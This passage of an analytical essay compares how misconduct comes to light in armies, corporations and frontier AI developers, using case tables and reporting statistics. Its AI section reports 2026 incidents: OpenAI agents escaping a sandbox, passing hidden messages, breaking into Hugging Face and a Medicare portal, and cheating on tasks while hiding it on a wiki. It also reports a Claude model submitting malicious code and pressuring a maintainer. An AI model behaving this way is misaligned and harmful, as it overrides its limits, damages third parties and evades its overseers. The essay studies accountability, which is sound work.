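Their other argument is that the people who committed the acts often went unpunished. Human rights advocates made this point when McBride went to prison before any alleged war criminal he had helped to expose, according to The Irish Times' *Australian court jails former military lawyer for sharing secret documents with journalists* (2024). Nobody stood trial for the Baghdad helicopter attack either. This is partly because leaks are easier to prove than killings. McBride admitted almost everything to the police, whereas prosecuting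 a murder in Afghanistan depends on soldiers who may refuse to talk. The imbalance is less sinister for that reason, but soldiers deciding whether to speak will still notice it.

A public-interest defence would let courts distinguish between leaking one video and leaking a quarter of a million cables. Canada has a narrow version of such a defence for certain officials bound to secrecy. They must have acted to reveal a crime, and must normally have tried an internal route first. Manning would probably have failed the requirement to try an internal route. McBride would have struggled to show that he acted to reveal a crime, because he alleged crimes by the investigators, not the soldiers.

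### Do prosecutions stop people reporting?

Andrew Wilkie, an Australian member of parliament and former intelligence officer, said after McBride's release that governments think it better to punish whistleblowers "and deter their colleagues". Mossop did stress deterrence when he sentenced McBride, but he meant to deter leaks. Nobody seems to have measured whether such sentences also discourage soldiers from going to an inspector general. This would be hard to measure, because a soldier who stays silent leaves no record and usually has several reasons.

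The best evidence of a chilling effect is about officials' willingness to talk to the press. Leonard Downie, a former executive editor of The Washington Post, interviewed 30 Washington journalists for the Committee to Protect Journalists in 2013. Many said leak prosecutions had made officials afraid to talk, even about unclassified matters. The journalists were describing their sources' fears and had an interest in the matter themselves, but their account is plausible.

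The evidence that soldiers fear the people around them is much stronger. Women at Fort Hood and the Australian soldiers who confided in Samantha Crompvoets described such fears, and Joseph Darby needed bodyguards even though he had reported the Abu Ghraib photographs as the rules intended. Preventing reprisals would probably increase internal reporting more than sparing leakers from prison would.

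Heavy sentences have not stopped leaks altogether. Hale leaked his documents within about a year of Manning's 35-year sentence. When one of the journalists asked McBride whether he was prepared to go to jail, he said he didn't want to but was willing to be named. McBride's arrest in September 2018 did not silence the special forces either. Brereton received most of his evidence about the worst killings a year or more later, although he could compel witnesses to answer.

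## Do internal channels really lag, or do only their failures become famous?

In nine of the fourteen cases below, the official inquiry that established the main facts began before the public knew about the misconduct. That counts against the claim that institutions act only after public exposure, even though most of these cases are famous scandals, which should have favored the claim.

| Case | First warning | Effective inquiry began | Public exposure | First public exposer | Decisive evidence |
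|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Lai | 16 March 1968 | 23 April 1969 | 13 November 1969 | Seymour Hersh | Soldiers' testimony |
| Tailhook | 8 September 1991 | 18 June 1992 | 29 October 1991 | San Diego Union | Interviews with 2,900 people |
| Aruush shooting, Somalia | 4 March 1993 | 15 April 1993 | 22 April 1993 | Canadian Press | Surgeon's account |
| Arone killing, Somalia | 16 March 1993 | 19 March 1993 | Late March 1993 | Pembroke Observer | Confession and photographs |
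| Walter Reed | 2003 | March 2007 | 18 February 2007 | The Washington Post, after Salon in 2005 | Four months of visits |
| Abu Ghraib | By October 2003 | 14 January 2004 | 28 April 2004 | CBS | Guards' photographs |
| Deception of the Tillmans | Late April 2004 | June 2005 | 29 May 2004 | The Army | Messages and medal papers |
| Haditha | By January 2006 | Early 2006 | March 2006 | Time | Iraqi student's video |
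| Mahmudiyah | 12 March 2006 | June 2006 | 30 June 2006 | U.S. military | Reports by two soldiers |
| Francis's bribery | June 2006 | 2012 | Autumn 2013 | Prosecutors | Francis's emails |
| Australian special forces | During the Afghan war | May 2016 | July 2017 | ABC | Testimony under immunity |
| Maywand | January 2010 | May 2010 | June 2010 | The Army | Stoner's account and a confession |
| British special forces | Early 2011 | None completed | 2019 | BBC and The Sunday Times | Officers' notes and emails |
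| Guillén's harassment | 2019 | July 2020 | Mid-2020 | Her family | Investigators' interviews |

The Marine Corps deserves little credit for the Haditha inquiry, since a reporter's questions started it. Exposure came before an effective inquiry at Tailhook and Walter Reed and in the Tillman and Guillén cases, and Britain has yet to complete one. The main question in those five cases, counting Britain's, was how commanders or senior officials had behaved. Most of the other nine concerned crimes by junior soldiers, which an institution can investigate without embarrassing whoever orders the investigation. Francis's bribery is the clearest exception.

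The institutions look worse when judged by their response to the first warning. In eight of the fourteen cases, an effective inquiry began more than six months after that warning, or none has yet been completed.

### Which date starts the clock?

How quickly the Army responded to My Lai depends on which report starts the count. Its inspector general had the case within 25 days of Ron Ridenhour's letter, which was dated 378 days after the massacre. But Hugh Thompson had complained on the day of the killings, 403 days before the case reached the inspector general.

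| Clock starts | Days to the official inquiry | Days to the first major story |
|---|---|---|
| My Lai: Thompson's complaint, 16 March 1968 | 403 | 607 |
| My Lai: Ridenhour's letter, 29 March 1969 | 25 | 229 |
| Abu Ghraib: Associated Press article, 1 November 2003 | 74 | 179 |
| Abu Ghraib: Darby's disc, 13 January 2004 | 1 | 106 |

Whether the Army or the press was first to act on Abu Ghraib depends on which news report is counted. Army detectives opened their inquiry one day after Joseph Darby gave them a disc of the photographs, and 105 days before CBS broadcast them. But the Associated Press had published former prisoners' accounts of abuse 74 days before the inquiry opened.

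Counting the lag from the later starting dates measures how fast investigators move once they have good evidence, while counting from the earlier ones measures the more important thing, how the institution treats people who are telling the truth but cannot yet prove it. The earlier dates rely on hindsight, though, because an officer who receives a complaint does not know whether it is true.

The end date is also debatable, because officials had issued brief notices in three of these cases before the story broke. The Army disclosed the murder charge against William Calley about ten weeks before Hersh's article. In March 1993 the coalition's press office in Somalia issued a release about Shidane Arone's death 12 days before Canadian headquarters gave journalists any information. The American command released a paragraph about detainee abuse 103 days before the CBS broadcast. If such notices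 count as public exposure, officials were first in seven of the fourteen cases instead of four. But it is hard to count them as exposure, because hardly any journalists followed them up.

### A hundred invented cases

A bigger problem with the table is that nearly every case is in it because it became a scandal. Suppose an army has 100 cases of serious misconduct in a decade. Its internal channels resolve 90 of them, and the guilty go to prison without anyone outside noticing. The channels fail in the other 10, which reporters and families expose. Because of this selection effect, a historian who studies only the 10 scandals will find that internal channels failed every time, although their true failure rate was 10%.

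Now suppose that a second army also has 100 cases, but its channels resolve none of them. Ninety stay hidden permanently and 10 become public. The historian again sees 10 scandals, so he or she cannot tell which army has the better channels. The historian can still learn from the scandals how internal channels fail, but needs a count of the other 90 cases to learn how often they fail.

### How many sexual assaults do the services hear about?

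The best count of hidden cases is for sexual assault, because the Pentagon both counts reports and surveys troops confidentially. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) estimates that 20,492 active-duty troops experienced "unwanted sexual contact", the survey's measure of sexual assault, in the year before the survey. The services received 7,998 reports in fiscal year 2025, of which 6,843 came from service members about incidents during their service. Dividing 6,843 by 20,492 gives the official reporting rate of 33%, up from 25% in 2023.

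The rate rose only because the estimated number of victims, initially 29,061, fell faster than the number of comparable reports, which dropped from 7,266 to 6,843 over the two years. The reports can also concern assaults from earlier years, whereas the survey covers only one year. The *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey* (Klauberg, Sovero Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) asked victims directly whether they had reported the assault. About 34% of the women and 16% of the men said they had, with no change since 2023. Weighted by the estimated numbers of female and male victims, those answers imply an overall reporting rate of about 25%.

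The true reporting rate could be much lower. Researchers at Brown University put the number of assaults at two to four times the official estimates, according to AframNews' *U.S. military sexual assault rates 2 to 4 times higher*. If their figure of 73,695 for 2023 is right, that year's reports covered about 10% of cases, not 25%. The campaign group Protect Our Defenders warned in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting, rather than fewer assaults, might explain the lower numbers for 2025.

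Between two-thirds and nine-tenths of these assaults therefore never reach internal channels. Victims most often stayed silent because they thought nothing would be done, did not consider the incident serious enough, or worried about a backlash from co-workers. The last worry is realistic, since Klauberg and colleagues found that 17% of the women and 19% of the men who reported an assault then experienced treatment that met the legal criteria for retaliation.

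Even so, the channels produce many results the public never notices. In fiscal year 2025 the Department of War had enough evidence to discipline the accused in 1,321 cases, few of which can have become national news. In another 2,976 cases the victim had chosen a restricted report, which gives access to care without starting a criminal investigation, so it would be unfair to count those as failures to investigate.

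### The Army's secret war-crimes files

After Hersh's articles on My Lai, the Army's staff set up a small group to collect allegations of other war crimes in Vietnam. By the mid-1970s the group had gathered about 9,000 pages. The government declassified them in the early 1990s, but almost nobody read them. In a 2006 Los Angeles Times article, *Civilian Killings Went Unpunished*, Turse reported that Army investigators had substantiated 320 incidents besides My Lai. These included seven massacres, in which at least 137 civilians died, and 141 instances of torture.

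The Army knew of many more of these crimes than it punished. Its investigators found enough evidence to charge 203 soldiers with harming civilians or prisoners. The Army court-martialled 57 of them and convicted 23. More than half of the substantiated cases ended with no action. The Army did not pursue suspects who had left the service, although its general counsel had advised in 1969 that it could.

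The selection effect cannot explain these figures, because most of the cases were not famous. However, the files are incomplete. A retired general who had served on the task force said that many war crimes never reached it. The files also list more than 500 allegations that the Army rejected or could not prove, but Deborah Nelson, who worked on the research with Turse, found that investigators had confirmed allegations in roughly a quarter of those cases.

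Jamie Henry, an Army medic, tried to report in September 1968 that men from his company had killed 19 civilians that February. The detective he saw asked what he was trying to pull. Henry waited until he had left the Army, then published his account and held a press conference in February 1970. Detectives interviewed him the next day and spent more than three years tracing his old comrades. In January 1974 they concluded that the massacre had happened and that there was evidence for murder charges against nine men over this and other killings. The files contain no sign that the Army took action against any of them. Henry did not learn until 2005 that the detectives had confirmed his story.

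Publicity started the effective inquiry in Henry's case, as the strong form of the claim predicts. But the press soon lost interest, and after that nobody outside the Army asked what the detectives had found.

The files also show that one famous success can mislead. Colonel William Wilson's My Lai inquiry makes the Army's inspector general look diligent, but his daily figure in American Heritage implies that the office received nearly 2,000 complaints a year. That same spring, the inspector general received a letter from a dozen members of an intelligence unit, who said American interrogators were abusing prisoners. According to Nelson, a major from the office threatened them with charges, and they kept quiet. Army investigators working on another case later found that the unit had tortured prisoners for 19 months. They identified 20 suspects, eight of whom admitted abuse, but the Army prosecuted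 nobody.

Two letters cannot establish a success rate for thousands of complaints, and the Pentagon inspector general's latest published totals do not supply one either.

People disagree about what the war-crimes group was for. The Toledo Blade's *Inquiry ended without justice* (2003) described it as a safeguard against cover-ups, but found it had not produced justice for the victims of Tiger Force. That Army unit's atrocities stayed out of the news until 2003, although summaries of the case had reached the White House in 1973. Former staff officers told Nelson that the group was meant to protect the administration and keep the Army "off the front page". Their account fits the results better, since the group collected a lot of evidence and told the public almost nothing.

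The gap between abuse and punishment persisted after Vietnam. By April 2006, Human Rights Watch had linked about 600 American personnel to the abuse of detainees but knew of only 64 courts-martial. The organisation compiled the figure of 600 itself, so that figure may include people against whom the evidence was weak.

### Who catches corporate fraud?

Corporate fraud offers a useful comparison because researchers have counted who detects it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started with shareholder lawsuits, removed the weak ones, and read about 800 news items per case to find out who first revealed the fraud. They credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

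The companies' own management and boards had revealed about a third of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees revealed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main market regulator, 7%.

When the economists gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, the media's share of detections rose to almost a quarter. Reporters have more to gain from a big case. A list of famous frauds will therefore exaggerate how often the press catches fraud, and a list of famous military scandals probably does the same.

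Dyck and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe frauds that nobody caught, or those that companies caught so early that the public never heard of them. Because of this selection effect, they considered their figure for internal detection "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate" of what companies prevent and correct.

The opposite bias affects ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by an association of fraud examiners. Its members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, most of which outsiders would never have heard about. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Internal audits uncovered another 15% of the frauds and management reviews 13%. Someone told the media about the fraud in only 1% of cases. This sample also leaves out undetected frauds, and an examiner is unlikely to have worked on a case that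 the company chose to ignore.

Across the two studies, internal detection looks normal and press detection looks rare, except in the biggest cases. But internal detection was not quick, since the typical fraud in the ACFE survey lasted 12 months before anyone caught it. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 and those by owners or executives 23. Executives may be better placed to hide theft, and subordinates may also be afraid to report them, either of which would apply to an army.

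### Slow to discover, slow to act or slow to disclose?

Internal channels discover many of the worst crimes quickly. After the killings at My Lai, in Somalia and near Mahmudiyah, somebody told a superior within about a day. Discovery is much slower for sexual assault, which most victims do not report, and it was much slower for the Australian murders, which soldiers concealed from officers for years. Internal channels depend heavily on people who are willing to talk. The same is true in companies, where tips uncover far more fraud than audits do.

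There is better evidence that internal channels are slow to act. Most of the cases in the table show this delay, and so do the Vietnam files, whose cases were not chosen for their fame. But internal channels are not always slow. Canadian military police were on their way within days of Arone's death, and the services discipline hundreds of people for sexual assault each year. Delay is most likely when a warning reflects badly on the person who receives it or on that person's superiors.

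The evidence most strongly supports the claim that institutions are slow to disclose what they already know. The Army had confessions from My Lai and Abu Ghraib months before the press had either story, and it kept 320 confirmed incidents in Vietnam out of public view for decades. Companies behave similarly. In the ACFE survey, 35% of those that did not report a fraud to the police gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

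Protecting a trial or a victim can justify some delay in releasing files, but it doesn't justify keeping the Vietnam files secret long after the Army had decided not to prosecute. Secrecy also makes the selection effect worse, because an army that doesn't publish the outcomes of its ordinary cases leaves outsiders to judge it by its scandals and has no good way to show that those scandals are unrepresentative.

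## How have failures at AI developers come to light so far?

Outsiders were also the first to make public some failures at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. It is harder to say who knew what inside these companies, because much of the evidence comes from them.

Accidents, silence and retaliation need separate treatment because a company can do badly on one and well on another. A model may do harm that its developer never intended, the developer may find out and not tell the people affected, and managers may punish employees who talk. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publicly disclosed one serious accident a day after linking it to its own models. After another accident, it waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

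### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He discussed his decision publicly, and in May the news site Vox reported the terms.

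Former employees knew about the agreement, but those who signed had promised not to mention it. Kokotajlo could talk because he had been willing to give up the money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to do so and bore his signature. Altman also said that staff had started changing the paperwork about a month earlier, which would mean the correction began before the article. Former employees learned only after the article appeared that OpenAI would release them from their promises.

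### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

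In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the first signs to May, when agents that should have been working separately began leaving one another notes in a shared software store. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders linked it to agents in the same kind of test that later led to the breach, and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

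On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The failure to act on 27 June is the more troubling, because staff understood much of what was happening and let it continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the message board in early July. The information had weakened as it was passed up to them, as Hugh Thompson's complaint did after My Lai, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was hiding a crime.

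Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI's responders to look further, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible that day and told the public on 21 July.

The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) criticizes OpenAI for disclosing the incident only after Hugging Face had. The order of events is correct, but the criticism is a little unfair because, by OpenAI's account, the company did not yet know that its agents were involved when Hugging Face disclosed it.

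OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers, and a third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before that, people had thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

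The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. When they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope of their review excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the incidents in May. They could describe what the agents had done, but the only account of how OpenAI's staff responded to the warnings comes from OpenAI.

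Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that knowing their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again had affected their judgment during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. An Army officer conducting a command investigation also works within limits set by the person who ordered it, but METR could publish its findings and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

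Reporters supplied some of the details. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that an agent had launched the attack from a system hosted by another company, Modal. OpenAI's technical report confirmed this and quoted Modal's statement that its platform was "not compromised in any way".

### Who disclosed the later incidents?

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader turned AI researcher, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. On DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that had been swapping ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Server logs pointed to a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes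 uses, and showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode.

The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publishing it on 4 September. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cited two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers.

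OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It reasonably complained that it could not respond properly to findings that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it. It also argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that breach. This explains why the wiki was missing from that report, but not why OpenAI had published nothing about it elsewhere. After the researchers published, OpenAI said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026). The wiki's moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June.

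The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past activity covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

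On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that runs Australia's Medicare that an OpenAI agent had hacked the Medicare portal. It sent the report to an email inbox for security tips from the public, and wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Agency staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government revealed the breach later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

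The government was responsible for some of the delay after 10 September, but OpenAI was responsible for the month before that. Officials had also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, so the government speaking first does not show that the company meant to stay silent. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it "should have handled our response better".

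OpenAI disclosed some incidents itself. On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with American government websites. According to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or accessed non-public information on its sites. Koch lists these incidents among "rogue agent attacks", which is too strong a term for reading public pages.

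The New York Times covered the same incidents that day, and it is unclear whether its reporters' questions prompted the announcement. *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of that report, quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

METR told The Decoder that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also reported that its agents had escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

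### Three dismissals and two resignations

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what the three had done.

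The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was working on agreements between companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring, believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

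Koch adds that Balesni was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang, by contrast, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of a technical error by OpenAI, and had reported it within minutes. Koch's summary that OpenAI reportedly fired people for sharing information with evaluators therefore fits the two men better than her.

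Both sides could be partly right, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders cannot judge whether that happened without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. The public evidence does not establish whether the dismissals were reprisals.

Two other employees had left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. This was Hubinger's personal estimate, not a formal reply from the company.

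David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI presented its risks, but in these accounts he and Coxon both criticised how a company was run, and neither revealed a hidden incident. Their resignations are warnings about the companies but do not show that either of them faced retaliation.

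### A British test and a review of Anthropic

Some failures come to light because evaluators are looking for them. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

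The institute had run the test that let the model reach a stranger's project, so it was not a neutral observer. It was investigating its own accident as well as Anthropic's model, and it deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing result of the replay.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, concerned disclosure rather than an accident. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

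METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since details of a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But people who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and METR could correct that impression only because Anthropic had given it access.

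### Who was first?

| Case | Type of failure | First public exposer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Threat against staff | Daniel Kokotajlo and Vox | May 2024 |
| Anthropic's test escapes | Accident | Anthropic, according to METR | By July 2026 |
| Hugging Face breach | Accident | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own agents | 16 and 21 July 2026 |
| German wiki | Accident; alleged silence | Von Arx and Slade Byrd, with Reuters | 4 September 2026 |
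| Medicare portal | Accident; late disclosure | Australian government | Late September 2026 |
| American government websites | Accident | OpenAI, or possibly The New York Times | 25 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Alleged retaliation | The Wall Street Journal | About 1 October 2026 |
| Claude's malicious code | Accident during a government test | Apparently the UK AI Security Institute | By October 2026 |
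| Anthropic's monitoring | Incomplete disclosure | METR | 20 October 2026 |

Outsiders were first in at least six of the nine cases, but this proportion means very little because eight of the cases date from a single year and six concern one company. The cases are also not independent. The Hugging Face breach made reporters and researchers look harder for rogue agents, and OpenAI found the Medicare and American government incidents by reviewing its own records.

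The selection effect is also at least as strong here as it is for armies. The table omits the dozens of other incidents that METR documented, and nobody has counted the accidents that developers noticed, fixed and never mentioned.

The table may also be unfair to OpenAI compared with its competitors. OpenAI could report the Medicare breach, however late, because it had searched billions of past runs. A developer whose agents had done the same thing would have had nothing to disclose if it had never searched.

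## Which lessons of the military record apply to AI developers?

Nobody can yet say how often AI developers suppress bad news, but companies could lose or bury reports in nearly all the ways that armed forces have. The military's remedies are harder to copy, because a developer has no courts-martial or standing inspector general, and American law may not protect an employee who reports a danger that no statute forbids.

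### What carries over

Colonel Henderson investigated his own brigade after My Lai. A developer's safety team is in a similar position when it examines a decision by the executives who set its budget. Outside evaluators are more independent, although they rely on the company for access and may want to be invited back. Internal investigators can still be useful. The detectives who acted on Joseph Darby's disc within a day worked for the Army, but not for the Abu Ghraib guards' commanders. A company's own investigators can probably deal with a careless engineer, but they are a poor choice for investigating why the chief executive released a model.

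The Navy's agents asked only about assaults at Tailhook and so learned little about what the admirals had known. Safety tests can also be too narrow. If a company asks an evaluator whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluator will probably not discover that the model deletes records of its own mistakes. Evaluators can at least tell readers what they could not examine, as METR did after its visit to OpenAI.

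At Walter Reed, complaints reached generals, but nobody had both the responsibility and the money to solve the whole problem. OpenAI's staff similarly understood much of what its agents were doing in June 2026 and let the test continue. A company can name one person who must decide what to do about each serious alarm and write down the reason. Deciding which alarms are serious is harder. Any sergeant should know that an allegation of murder matters, but a note from one agent to another may be the start of a break-in or unimportant.

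Developers could have much better evidence than armies, because they can log in detail what their agents do. But the developer decides how long to keep the logs, whether to search them and who may read them. Canada's Somalia inquiry similarly depended on the defence department for documents, and spent months dealing with missing and altered ones. Logs will settle a dispute only if someone outside the company can insist on seeing them.

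The part of the military record that AI developers would find hardest to reproduce is a recipient for complaints outside the hierarchy. Ron Ridenhour's letter worked because the Army had an inspector general whose investigator could order soldiers to testify. An AI engineer could write to just as many members of Congress, but those members would have no inspector with standing authority over the company to forward the letter to. Members could question the company themselves, but Koch writes that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked.

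### How companies differ from armies

Inspectors general sometimes find problems that nobody has leaked. *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions* (Wagner, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on the secrecy agreements of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. No official had the job of checking OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public because Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose his equity. Companies are easier to challenge in one respect, since employees and injured outsiders can often sue them and obtain documents through the lawsuit. The whistleblower act that covers American service members does not let them sue over reprisals.

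An AI engineer can also resign, which a soldier in Maywand could not. But much of an engineer's pay may be in equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount Kokotajlo risked at nearly $2 million. Resigning also ends access to the evidence, so someone who leaves in protest may be unable to prove their claims, even if they are free to speak.

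Killing unarmed civilians was a crime long before My Lai, but much of what AI employees fear is legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts. The closest military parallel is Daniel Hale, who objected to the results of drone strikes that the government considered lawful.

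An AI incident may also leave no victim or family to ask questions. The Tillman and Guillén families pressed the Army for answers because they had lost someone. A model that nearly escapes from a test has harmed nobody, so no one outside the company has a reason to ask about it.

Finally, misconduct by AI agents may have fewer witnesses. Ridenhour heard about My Lai from five men, and Colonel Wilson could then look for dozens more. If AI agents do a week's work overnight, perhaps only one engineer will read the log. Logs avoid some problems with human witnesses, who can forget what happened or agree on a shared story, as Wilson thought soldiers did. But agents can try to hide what they are doing, as those on the German wiki did.

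### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the protection excludes most engineers and all contractors.

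The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway, a rule that does not protect American soldiers.

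Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Sayidali and colleagues rightly object to the catastrophic threshold, since an employee who finds a flaw can rarely predict how many people it will injure. But they do not mention that the act also protects reports of violations of the act itself, which need not involve a catastrophe. Since the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, this protection could apply to many cover-ups.

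The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, which includes contractors and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Unlike American military law, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have not acted in time. However, the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive would probably do little for someone dismissed in California by a Californian company.

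### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required whistleblowers to wait for a catastrophe. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same phrase for dangers to public health or safety, so an Air Force technician already has a protection that an engineer at an AI company may lack.

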